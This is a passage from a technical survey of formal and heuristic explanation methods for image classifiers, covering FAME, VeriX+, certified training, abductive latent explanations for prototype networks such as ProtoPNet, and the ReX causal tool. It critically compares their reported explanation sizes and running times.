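Some of the pixels that FAME keeps may be unnecessary. FAME estimates how many by attacking the network once for each kept pixel, letting that pixel vary along with the free ones. If the attack changes the class, the pixel is necessary, given the pixels already freed. These attacks can run in parallel because freeing more pixels never removes a counterexample.

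The remaining pixels are candidates, with neither a proof that they can vary nor a counterexample. Their number is an upper limit on how many more pixels an exact search could remove. An optional VeriX+ pass then checks them with the verifier Marabou. The table gives averages per image.

| Network | Kept by FAME | Candidates after the attacks | Removed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225.1 | 44.2 | 0.7 |
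| MNIST, convolutional | 122.1 | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 332.7 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 322.4 | 219.6 | 0.0 |

*FAME* reports the number of candidates as the average distance to minimality, but the last column suggests that the real distance is much smaller. If Marabou finished all its checks, nearly all the candidates were necessary, and the attacks missed the counterexamples because they used a fast one-step method. If some checks timed out, a few more pixels may be unnecessary. The distance is measured to a subset-minimal explanation inside the set that FAME found, and a smallest explanation overall could be much smaller.

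### Sizes and times against VeriX+

The next table compares FAME's greedy version with VeriX+ on the same four networks. The radius is 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, and the averages leave out images that need no fixed pixels.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 448 pixels, 0.4 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
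| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 190 pixels, 0.5 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 243 pixels, 1.0 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 379 pixels, 1.4 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

With repeated rounds, FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, including 25 times faster on the convolutional GTSRB network, and its explanations were smaller on three of the four. Although FAME is approximate, it can find smaller explanations than the exact VeriX+ because VeriX+ guarantees only subset-minimality, and the size of its result depends on the path the search takes.

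On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s, which contradicts the paper's statement that they are consistently smaller. The average explanation for this network also grew from 243 pixels after one round to 333 after repeated rounds, even though further rounds only add pixels to the free set and so should not enlarge the explanation. The paper does not explain this increase, so the 243 is hard to interpret.

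Using a MILP solver made little difference to the size of the explanations. In a single round, it found explanations 6 to 9 pixels smaller than the greedy search did, but took 9 to 13 times as long. With repeated rounds, the greedy search was about twice as fast, and its explanations were slightly smaller on both MNIST networks (225 pixels against 230, and 122 against 125). This can happen because the largest batch in one round is not always the best start for the next.

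Going by the architectures listed in *FAME*, each of these networks has only 20 ReLUs, although the paper describes them as medium to large. VeriX+ can handle networks of this size with a complete verifier, so they are a fair test of explanation size but provide little evidence of how well *FAME* scales.

### A residual network on CIFAR-10

A better test of scale is ResNet-2B, a network from the verification competition with two residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose input is added to their output. Its first layer alone has 2,048 ReLUs. The test used 100 CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels each, a radius of 2/255 and a data-centre GPU. The three colour values of each pixel counted as one feature. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network.

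One round of greedy freeing released an average of 5.5 pixels, because the bounds over the initial domain were too loose. Repeated rounds took about 32 minutes and released 476 pixels, or 47% of the image, compared with 478 for the MILP version.

The reported average for the full method is lower, at 241 freed pixels. Its last stage can only free more pixels, so the average should be at least 476 if it covers the same images. *FAME* does not explain the difference. The average explanation contains about 550 or about 780 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on which figure is right. Nobody has measured how many of these are necessary.

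### Which versions call no solver

Only the greedy version of FAME with CROWN bounds is solver-free. That version covers the single round, the repeated rounds and the final test of individual pixels. The attacks don't need a solver either, but the final VeriX+ pass does.

The MILP version uses a solver only to choose pixels, not to analyze the network. A solver error could make the explanation larger than necessary, but adding up the losses of the chosen pixels would reveal an incorrect explanation. A deletion search that uses Marabou or Gurobi has no such simple check, because it relies on the solver's answer as the proof.

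A method can use bounds and still call a solver. VeriX+, by Wu, Li and colleagues, still uses Marabou for every check, and FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, sometimes calls Gurobi. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs the verifier CORA on simplified versions of the network and refines them where necessary.

### When the bounds are too loose

Every unstable ReLU adds error, and errors in early layers widen the bounds used in later layers. For ordinary MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues proved an average radius of 0.026 with three layers but only 0.010 with four. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.0017, less than half a brightness level out of 255. All pixels could vary in these tests, and the proofs ruled out only one randomly chosen other class.

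At a radius of 0.05, which is usual for MNIST explanations, bounds over the whole neighbourhood would prove nothing about most images on such networks. A method based on bounds then has to start by letting only a few pixels vary, and it may be unable to free more than a few. *FAME* also attributes the size of its ResNet explanations mainly to loose bounds and suggests optimising α.

Optimised bounds would help, but for given limits L and U they cannot be tighter than the triangle relaxation, which itself fails on the network P from the hardness proof. Bound propagation takes polynomial time, so some such failures are unavoidable unless P = NP.

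### Certified training

One way to avoid loose bounds is to train the network so that its bounds are tight. Certified training uses interval propagation or linear bounds to compute an upper bound on the worst error within a neighbourhood of each training image, and reduces that bound instead of the error on the image itself. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight, for example by leaving fewer ReLUs unstable.

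Xu and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, using two types of text classifier that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The last two columns give the percentage of test sentences that the bounds prove are classified correctly even when synonyms replace up to six words.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy (%) | Proved with intervals (%) | Proved with linear bounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
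| LSTM | ordinary | 85 | 0.6 | 0 |
| LSTM | certified | 79–80 | 76 | 77 |
| Transformer | ordinary | 82 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Transformer | certified | 78 | 77 | 77 |

After ordinary training, linear bounds were useful for only one of the two classifiers. After certified training, even plain intervals were enough to prove nearly every correct answer, but accuracy was about four to five percentage points lower.

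Accuracy falls much further on images. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the best network that Xu and colleagues trained classified 46% of test images correctly, and the bounds proved that 33% were classified correctly throughout the neighbourhood. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best figures were 28% and 16%, even with a radius of only 1/255. These results date from 2020, and later training methods have improved on them.

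Certified training has another drawback for explanations, because a network that is provably robust within a radius has empty explanations at that radius. Informative explanations need a larger radius than the one used in training, and the bounds become loose again there. De Palma and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for a radius of 0.2 and explained them at 0.25. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 2/255 and explained at 8/255 or 16/255. Even with branch and bound, many of their checks on these networks ended undecided.

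De Palma and colleagues suggest developing training methods aimed at explanations as well as accuracy. Such a method would need to keep the bounds tight when many pixels vary, without making the network so insensitive that no pixel matters.

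## Solver-free search over a network's internal features

Propagated bounds loosen as they pass through the layers between the pixels and the score. One way to avoid this is to fix some of the internal features near the end of the network instead of pixels. This gives a latent explanation, which is a sufficient explanation stated in terms of values inside the network. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) develops such explanations for prototype networks, whose last layers are simple enough to analyse without a solver.

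### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It works in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, the encoder, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. For the bird photographs the grid is 7 by 7, and each vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
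2. The prototype layer measures the distance d between each patch's vector and each prototype, which is a stored vector of the same length. It converts the distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + η)), where η is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite.
3. Max-pooling keeps each prototype's highest score over all patches. This number is the prototype's activation.
4. A linear layer multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up to give one logit per class.

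Each class has ten prototypes. Training moves an image's feature vectors towards prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class, so a user can see the patch it came from.

According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, researchers consider them interpretable by design because the decision layer is linear and depends only on the prototypes, which show real parts of the training data. The usual explanation for a prediction lists the prototypes with the highest activations.

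### The penguin example

Soria and colleagues use an invented network to show that such a list may not justify the prediction. The network has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and compares four patches with five prototypes. The paper names the prototypes only to help the reader, since a real network's prototypes have no names.

| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
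|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Activation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The emperor logit is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal logit is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation listing only the top prototype would attribute the prediction to a royal beak with activation 8.

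An image with activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 would fit the same explanation, because its highest activation is also the royal beak, at 8. But its royal logit is still 115 and its emperor logit is 137, so the network would classify it as an emperor penguin.

### The worst-case class test

A list of the k highest prototype activations also bounds the unlisted ones, which must lie between 0 and the lowest activation on the list. To test whether the list guarantees the predicted class, Soria and colleagues compare that class with each other class in turn. They set each unlisted activation to its upper bound if its weight for the other class is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and to 0 otherwise. If the predicted class still wins every comparison, the list is sufficient.

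| Listed prototypes | Worst-case activations | Emperor | Royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak (8) | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0 | 216 | 120 |
| Royal beak (8), emperor neck patch (3) | 3, 3, 3, 8, 0 | 81 | 95 |

The top prototype alone fails the test, but the top two pass it. The neck patch is typical of emperor penguins, so it counts against the prediction, but it belongs in the explanation because its activation of 3 lowers the maximum possible activation of every prototype ranked below it.

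The test is easy because the final layer is linear, so each activation's worst value can be chosen separately, as in a perceptron.

### Three ways to bound the missing scores

The top-k method uses only the ceiling. It lists prototypes in order of activation and stops as soon as the test succeeds. The other two methods use the prototypes' positions, which are known after training. Their explanations consist of patch-prototype pairs, each with the distance between the patch's vector and the prototype.

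One of these methods uses the triangle inequality. If a patch's vector is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, then the vector is between 4 and 6 away from B. The similarity score falls as distance grows, so limits on the distance give limits on the score. A patch that closely matches one prototype therefore can't closely match any prototype far from that one.

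The hypersphere method combines several distances. Each known distance places the vector on a sphere around a prototype, and two such spheres meet in a smaller sphere. If prototypes A and B are 6 apart and the vector is 5 from each, it must lie exactly 4 from their midpoint. Each additional distance can shrink this radius but never increase it.

Neither method always gives the tighter limits. The table continues the example with two possible positions for a third prototype, both 10 away from the midpoint.

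| Position of the third prototype | Triangle inequality | Hypersphere |
|---|---|---|
| At a right angle to the line through A and B | 5.4 to 15.4 | 6 to 14 |
| On the line through A and B | 8 to 12 | 6 to 14 |

The published formula for the new sphere's centre is wrong in some cases, because it always places the centre on the side of the first prototype that faces the second, and the correct centre can lie on the other side. For example, if the prototypes are 4 apart and the vector is 13 from the first and 15 from the second, the centre should lie 5 behind the first prototype. The formula places it 5 in front, and the resulting sphere of radius 12 misses the vector, which is 15.6 from that centre. A program that followed the formula could therefore accept insufficient explanations. Starting from the prototype farther from the vector avoids the problem.

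Once every pair has limits, each prototype's activation lies between the highest of its lower limits and the highest of its upper limits across all patches. The class test then works as before. A patch with no pair in the explanation could match any prototype perfectly, so in practice every patch needs at least one pair.

### Adding pairs, then removing them

The search over pairs has a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass adds the remaining pair with the smallest distance, recomputes the limits and repeats the class test, until the predicted class beats all others. A variant takes the patches in turn to avoid adding many pairs for one patch while neglecting the rest.

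The backward pass is a deletion search over the pairs. If the test fails without a pair, the search puts the pair back and marks it as necessary. It ends when only marked pairs are left.

The cost of both passes is polynomial. Suppose the network has m prototypes, L patches and C classes. Adding or removing a pair changes the limits for only one patch. With the triangle inequality, recomputing them means comparing at most m unknown distances with at most m known ones. Updating the activations takes about mL steps, and the class test takes about Cm. There are mL pairs, and each enters at most once and comes up for removal at most once, so the total is at most about

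2mL(m² + mL + Cm).

For CUB200, with 2,000 prototypes, 49 patches and 200 classes, this takes about 9 × 10^11 steps. The top-k search needs at most m tests of Cm steps each, or about 8 × 10^8 steps in total. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues that preceded the main one, reports that the top-k search took an average of 0.6 seconds per CUB200 image.

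### An easier question

Soria and colleagues call the latent method's polynomial running time a significant advantage over SMT and MILP methods for pixel explanations, which they describe as NP-hard. But the two kinds of method solve different problems. Computing a pixel explanation of a prototype network would require determining how the feature vectors can change when the free pixels vary. That means analysing the encoder, which contains nearly all the ReLUs and makes the sufficiency check coNP-complete. The latent method avoids this analysis because it runs the encoder only once, on the original image.

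Without the encoder, the question would also be easy for solvers. The class test computes the minimum of a linear expression in which each variable has its own interval, and a MILP solver would treat this as a linear program with no binary variables. The method is fast because it places its condition on internal features, and it would still run in polynomial time if it called a linear programming solver for each test.

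Every image whose features meet the condition is guaranteed to get the same class, over the full pixel range and without any radius ε. But the only practical way to check whether an image meets the condition is to run the encoder on it. Sälzer and Lange's hardness result suggests that it can be very hard even to decide whether any image other than the original meets it. A pixel explanation describes its images directly, since anyone can produce one by keeping the fixed pixels and changing the others.

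A latent explanation doesn't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same under small changes to the pixels, because such a change can alter every feature vector, and the explanation then no longer applies. Marking the patches in the explanation also doesn't turn it into a small set of pixels. In a 7-by-7 grid, each patch nominally covers 32 by 32 pixels, but in a deep encoder its feature vector depends on a much larger area.

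In their workshop paper, Soria and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations assume the encoder represents the image properly, and that the user cannot see how the encoder arrives at the similarity scores.

### Is the result subset-minimal?

In the main paper, a latent explanation is subset-minimal if, for every smaller subset, some actual image meets the subset's condition but gets another class. The backward pass never looks for such an image, so its result is minimal only relative to the bounds, as is the result of a pixel search with propagated bounds.

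The difference has two causes. The class test lets all activations reach their worst values together, although there may be no set of feature vectors that produces that combination. Even if such vectors exist, the encoder may not produce them for any image. In the penguin example, the top prototype fails the test because of a hypothetical bird with strong emperor and royal features at once. If no image had that combination, the royal beak might be sufficient by itself. The claim that the top-k method returns the smallest possible explanation is limited in the same way, because the method finds the shortest list that passes this test.

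For misclassified CUB200 images, the triangle method returned all 98,000 pairs, many more than necessary. In a plane, the distances to three points that are not on one line determine a position. Likewise, if feature vectors have D numbers, the distances to at most D + 1 suitably chosen prototypes determine the distances to all the others. In the networks of Chen and colleagues, D is no larger than 512, so 513 pairs per patch are always enough. For a 7-by-7 grid that makes 25,137 pairs, so no larger explanation for such a network can be subset-minimal in the absolute sense.

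The hypersphere method's explanations may not even be minimal relative to its own bounds. The backward pass assumes that a necessary pair stays necessary after other pairs are removed. This holds if adding pairs can only tighten the bounds, as with the triangle inequality. In the example with a third prototype on the line through A and B, the distance to A alone shows that the vector is at least 8 from the third prototype, but adding the distance to B moves the centre and lowers this bound to 6. Removing a pair can therefore tighten a bound, so a pair marked as necessary may later become removable.

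### How large the explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven datasets. The table gives the average number of prototypes in the top-k explanations and of pairs in the triangle-inequality explanations. The averages for pairs come from five random images per class, except on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Patches | Top-k, correct | Top-k, incorrect | Triangle, correct | Triangle, incorrect |
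|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 9 | – | 6 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Oxford Pet | 49 | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 49 | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB200 | 49 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

On every dataset except MNIST, the top-k explanations contain more than ten prototypes on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading for these networks, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The average for correct predictions on Stanford Cars is 12, so many images could still need fewer than ten. Also, a list that fails the class test has not been proved to guarantee the class, but no one has shown an image that fits the list and gets another class.

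In a network with ten equally weighted prototypes per class, an explanation that needs more than ten prototypes shows that other classes' prototypes are among the most active. If the ten highest activations all belonged to the predicted class, listing those ten would be enough. Another class could have at most ten activations at the ceiling, and none of the listed ten would be below it, so no other class could score higher. The workshop paper likewise suggests that long explanations come from a disorganised feature space, in which the prototypes of different classes are not clearly separated.

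For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the triangle method needs far fewer numbers than the top-k method. These networks have only one patch, so the comparison is fair, but that patch is the whole image, so a pair doesn't show where a feature is. With several patches, Soria and colleagues multiply the top-k size by the number of patches before comparing. On CUB200, this raises the count from 217 prototypes to 10,632, although the user would see only 217 activations and one ceiling.

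Misclassified images have longer explanations on every dataset that includes them, and Soria and colleagues suggest this could serve as a sign of uncertainty. On Oxford Pet and CUB200, the triangle explanations for these images contain every possible pair, so they list the prototype layer's full output. Soria and colleagues report the same for Oxford Flowers, but the 974 pairs in their table are only 6% of the 16,320 possible ones. The MNIST result is also puzzling, because six pairs are too few to include one for each of 16 patches.

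Soria and colleagues report no results for the hypersphere method on the four datasets with the most detailed images because it exceeded a two-day limit, despite its polynomial bound on running time. They also found that standard software makes noticeable errors when computing distances, so they sometimes widened the bounds to be safe, which may have lengthened the explanations.

### The 2026 extension to other architectures

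Many newer prototype networks do not use ordinary distances. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bounds to several of these networks. The top-k method only needs a different value for the lowest possible activation, while the other methods depend on how each network measures similarity.

TesNet measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Angles obey a triangle inequality, so if a feature vector is 30 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 90 degrees from a second, the vector is between 60 and 120 degrees from the second, and its similarity to the second is between −0.5 and 0.5. Caps, which are circular regions on the surface of a sphere, replace the intersecting hyperspheres. Their centre has a signed position, which avoids the error in the earlier formula.

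In Gaussian networks, each prototype has its own width as well as a position. The method multiplies by the width to recover an ordinary distance, applies the old bounds, and converts the result back.

PIP-Net passes each patch through a softmax, so the patch's similarities to all prototypes add up to 1. If the explanation includes two similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 for a patch, no other can exceed 0.1. PIP-Net's final weights are also non-negative and mostly zero. Another method therefore starts by listing every prototype with a positive weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact logit. It then adds the prototypes that most reduce the highest possible logit of a competing class.

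ProtoPool changes the pooling step by defining a prototype's activation as its highest similarity to any patch minus its average similarity over all patches. This discourages prototypes that match the background. The explanation method bounds the maximum and the average separately. The activation's lower bound is then the maximum's lower bound minus the average's upper bound, and its upper bound is the maximum's upper bound minus the average's lower bound.

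The next table gives average explanation sizes. The top-k columns count prototypes and the others count pairs.

| Network | Flowers: top-k | Triangle | Sphere or cap | CUB200: top-k | Triangle | Sphere or cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 5,273 | 675 | 314 | 1,950 | 1,349 |
| TesNet | 295 | 10,438 | 187 | 58 | timeout | timeout |
| Gaussian | 257 | 1,022 | 931 | 95 | timeout | timeout |
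| ProtoPool | – | – | – | 67 | 893 | 272 |

The hypersphere method now finishes on ProtoPNet. It took an average of 12 seconds per image on Flowers and 41 minutes on CUB200, where top-k took about 1 second. On Flowers, it was five times faster than the triangle method because it needed far fewer pairs.

The new results don't fit the earlier finding that every misclassified CUB200 image needs all 98,000 pairs. The new ProtoPNet misclassifies about 16% of test images, so if each of those needed 98,000 pairs, the average over a representative sample would be above 15,000 instead of 1,950. The earlier figure seems to depend on the particular network or program.

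PIP-Net had some of the shortest explanations. They averaged 103 prototypes on Flowers and 30 on Pets with the method for sparse weights, and 18 on CUB200 with top-k. TesNet's top-k explanations on Pets were shorter, using 4.4% of its 370 prototypes (ten for each of the 37 breeds), or about 16, although Soria and colleagues state that PIP-Net has the smallest explanations on all three datasets.

On CUB200, the standard deviations of the top-k sizes for PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian network are more than twice the averages. A few very long explanations must be raising the averages, so a typical image may need far fewer prototypes than the average, perhaps no more than the ten that ProtoPNet's designers intended.

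Soria and colleagues recommend comparing networks by dividing an explanation's size by the largest possible size. By this measure, PIP-Net's softmax bounds do best on Flowers, with 0.2% of all pairs, but that is still 250 pairs. A finer grid would lower the percentage without making the explanation easier to read.

### Are pixels the wrong unit?

Soria and colleagues argue that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for explaining a network's decision to a person. A set of pixels reflects how the network processes the image, whereas people reason with parts and concepts, and can apply what they learn about a beak or a crest to other images. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, also object that pixels often lack conceptual meaning.

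The argument is persuasive because a pixel explanation of a bird photograph may prove that a few hundred scattered points determine the species without showing which part of the bird mattered. But replacing pixels with prototypes helps only if the network's measure of similarity matches the user's, and there is evidence that it may not.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested three ProtoPNets trained on CUB200. In one experiment, they changed parts of a photograph by at most 8/255 per pixel value, too little for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph, but after the change it matched the belly with a high score. The networks still classified all the altered images correctly.

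In their other experiment, which needed no attack, they compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which people can barely distinguish from the originals. When they tested the networks on uncompressed images of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The networks had learned to rely on traces of the compression, but the prototypes shown to users were parts of birds. A latent explanation for such a network could be provably sufficient and still lead the user to believe that the shape of a head decided the class. Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training and more varied training images made the matches more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy.

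The size of these latent explanations is another difficulty. In the workshop paper, Soria and colleagues write that it would be dishonest to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable, and the main paper makes a similar point about explanations with thousands of pairs. Pixel explanations can also contain hundreds of elements, but a user can see them all at once as a picture, which isn't possible with a list of 671 distances. Pixel explanations also apply to ordinary classifiers, whereas these latent explanations require a network built around prototypes.

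Named concepts can make explanations shorter. Canizales and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to find directions in a classifier's feature space that correspond to words such as "harbour" or "forest". Their explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the class the same when any of the others are erased from the features. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone is enough.

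Checking such a set exactly would mean running the network's last layers on every combination of the other concepts, or 2^n runs for n concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it for the networks they explain. Erasing one concept can also change the strength of others. The explanations are easier to read than lists of prototype distances, but their sufficiency depends on that assumption, which Soria and colleagues' bounds do not require.

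## Searching for pixel sets by running the network alone

A set of pixels is much easier to test if all the other pixels are masked, meaning set to a known baseline value. A single run of the network then shows whether the class stays the same. A search built on such runs needs no access to weights or layers, so it works on image classifiers far too large for any complete verifier. The explanations it finds are weaker, because they are only shown to keep the class when the other pixels are masked. Finding a smallest such set is still NP-complete, so practical methods rely on heuristics.

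### How ReX works

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe ReX, a tool that takes its definitions from the theory of actual causality. In their causal model, each pixel is a variable with two values, original or masked, and the outcome is whether the network still predicts the original class. ReX works in six steps:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
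2. Run the network on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. There are 15 combinations with at least one visible rectangle, and one of them is the whole image, so 14 runs are enough.
3. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility. This is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest combination that includes the rectangle, keeps the class and has no unnecessary members. If there is no such combination, it is 0.
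4. Take the smallest combination that keeps the class, cut its rectangles into four again, and repeat steps 2 and 3. If the combination has several rectangles, refine one while the others stay visible. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times in all. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels and average the results.
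6. Mask the whole image, then restore pixels in order of responsibility, highest first, until the original class returns.

The random restarts matter because one cut may split the decisive object into four equally important pieces. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one cut gave only a crude map. After ten cuts, the map had two separate peaks, one on each side of the person.

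The published pseudocode does not quite match step 3. It uses 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other rectangles that must be masked before masking this one changes the class. If the class needs both left-hand rectangles, the definition gives each of them 1/2, but this formula gives each of them 1. The difference can change the order of the pixels but not the validity of the result, because step 6 tests the final set on the network.

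Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of network runs grows at most in proportion to 2^s·n·N, where s is the number of parts per cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting cuts. For a 224-by-224-pixel image and the default settings, this product is about 16 million. The actual number is usually far smaller. If every cut made four equal parts and only one needed refining, seven levels would be enough, which would take about 2,000 runs over 20 starting cuts. Step 6 adds at most one run per restored pixel.

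### Beam search over patches and superpixels

An older method, from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), divides each image into 49 patches in advance and searches over combinations of them. Its beam search keeps a fixed number w of candidate sets, starting with the w patches that score highest on a heat map. At each step it extends every set by each of the 15 highest-scoring patches not yet in it, runs the network on all the extended sets and keeps the best w. It accepts a set when the network's confidence in the original class reaches 90% of its value on the whole image. With w = 15, growing the sets to ten patches takes about 2,000 runs.

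ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On its 50,000 validation images, the search explained about 80% of a VGG network's predictions with ten patches or fewer. Ten patches cover a fifth of the image. Ranking patches with Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, explained only about half of the images with ten patches. The widest search found nearly two explanations per image that shared no patch, and between four and five when any two explanations could share one patch.

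*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) replaces the square patches with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It blurs the rest of the image instead of blacking it out, then matches the superpixels to named parts such as a beak or a wing and combines the results into rules for a whole class.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) point out in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that the 90% threshold does not guarantee that the network still predicts the original class. If the network's confidence in that class is 30% for the whole image, a set of pixels that reaches 27% passes even if another class has 40%. ReX requires the original class to come first, but it accepts any confidence. In one photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 60% for the whole image and 4% for the pixels that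 ReX selected.

### Explanation sizes and running times

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Large and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used four collections of photographs, including one in which they had covered part of each ImageNet picture with a black shape. To make the comparison fair, they also applied step 6 to the other methods' pixel rankings. The table gives the average percentage of the image that each method needed on ImageNet.

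| Method | What it uses | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | network runs | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| LIME | network runs | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | network runs | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | network runs | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |
| Grad-CAM | internal layers | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 40.6 | 47.1 | 34.1 |

ReX's pixel sets had the smallest average size in all 12 pairings of network and image collection. The paper's introduction gives the typical size as 3% to 5% of the image, which fits two of the networks but not the ViT, where the averages ran from 14% to 22%. On the partly covered pictures, 97% of the pixels ReX selected for ResNet50 lay outside the black shape.

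The results are less consistent on a second measure, the insertion curve, which tracks how fast the network's confidence rises as pixels are added back in ranked order. ReX scored highest in seven of the 12 pairings, but LIME beat it on all four collections with the ViT. Chockler and colleagues' claim that ReX is superior on all measures of this kind is therefore too strong.

ReX took about 6 seconds per image on one GPU, including extracting the pixel set. Grad-CAM computes its map almost instantly, but its noisier ranking makes extraction slower, so it took about 4 seconds in total. RISE took about 10 seconds for the map alone. Chockler and colleagues conclude that there is little trade-off between quality and compute. This holds across these tools, since ReX produced the smallest explanations and took only about 2 seconds longer than Grad-CAM. The test did not measure how the size of ReX's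 explanations changes when it has more or less time.

They also conclude that a method without access to the network's internals can match methods that have it. The evidence supports this for heat maps. ReX needed fewer pixels than Grad-CAM in every case, though only slightly fewer on ConvNeXt with ImageNet. The experiment did not compare ReX with verifiers, which use the network's weights to construct proofs.

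Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 15 ImageNet classifiers, some with over a billion parameters. The average pixel set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt to 25% for an Inception network. Every network needed more pixels for images it misclassified.

### What one baseline guarantees

ReX guarantees that the network predicts the original class when the pixels in the set keep their values and all the others are set to the baseline. The guarantee covers only that one image, and the last run in step 6 proves it.

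The altered three-pixel network from the first section shows how little may follow for other images. Its score is

s = 2·x1 − ReLU(x2 − x3) − ReLU(x3 − x2) − 1.2,

and the image (1, 1, 1) belongs to class A with a score of 0.8. With a baseline of 0, keeping only x1 gives the image (1, 0, 0), which also scores 0.8, so {x1} is a valid result for ReX. Restoring x2 to its original value gives (1, 1, 0), with a score of −0.2 and class B.

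Restoring original pixels can change a real network's prediction too. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a set of pixels that ResNet50 classifies as "ladybug", the same label it gives the whole photograph. Restoring a few more original pixels changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt. The number of added pixels was 10 according to the caption and 20 according to the text.

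The choice of baseline also affects the size of the set. Shitole and colleagues found that smaller sets were enough when they blurred the rest of the image instead of setting it to zero, probably because black patches create artificial edges. Kelly and colleagues point out that nearly every image ReX tests is unlike anything in the training data. A large set may therefore be due as much to the network's difficulty with masked images as to how much of the image its classification depends on.

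If the network already assigns the original class to a fully masked image, the explanation is the empty set. This is a problem for classes that mean the absence of something. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, consider masking less informative for brain scans classified as tumour-free, since there is no tumour to locate. For these scans, they instead look for a small change that makes the classifier report a tumour.

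Chockler and colleagues chose a single baseline deliberately. They argue that explanations of images are much less intuitive if the class must hold whatever values the other pixels take. That may be right for a user who wants to see which part of a picture resembles a ladybug, but a single baseline doesn't guarantee that the class will hold when the rest of the picture changes in other ways.

### Minimal or approximately minimal

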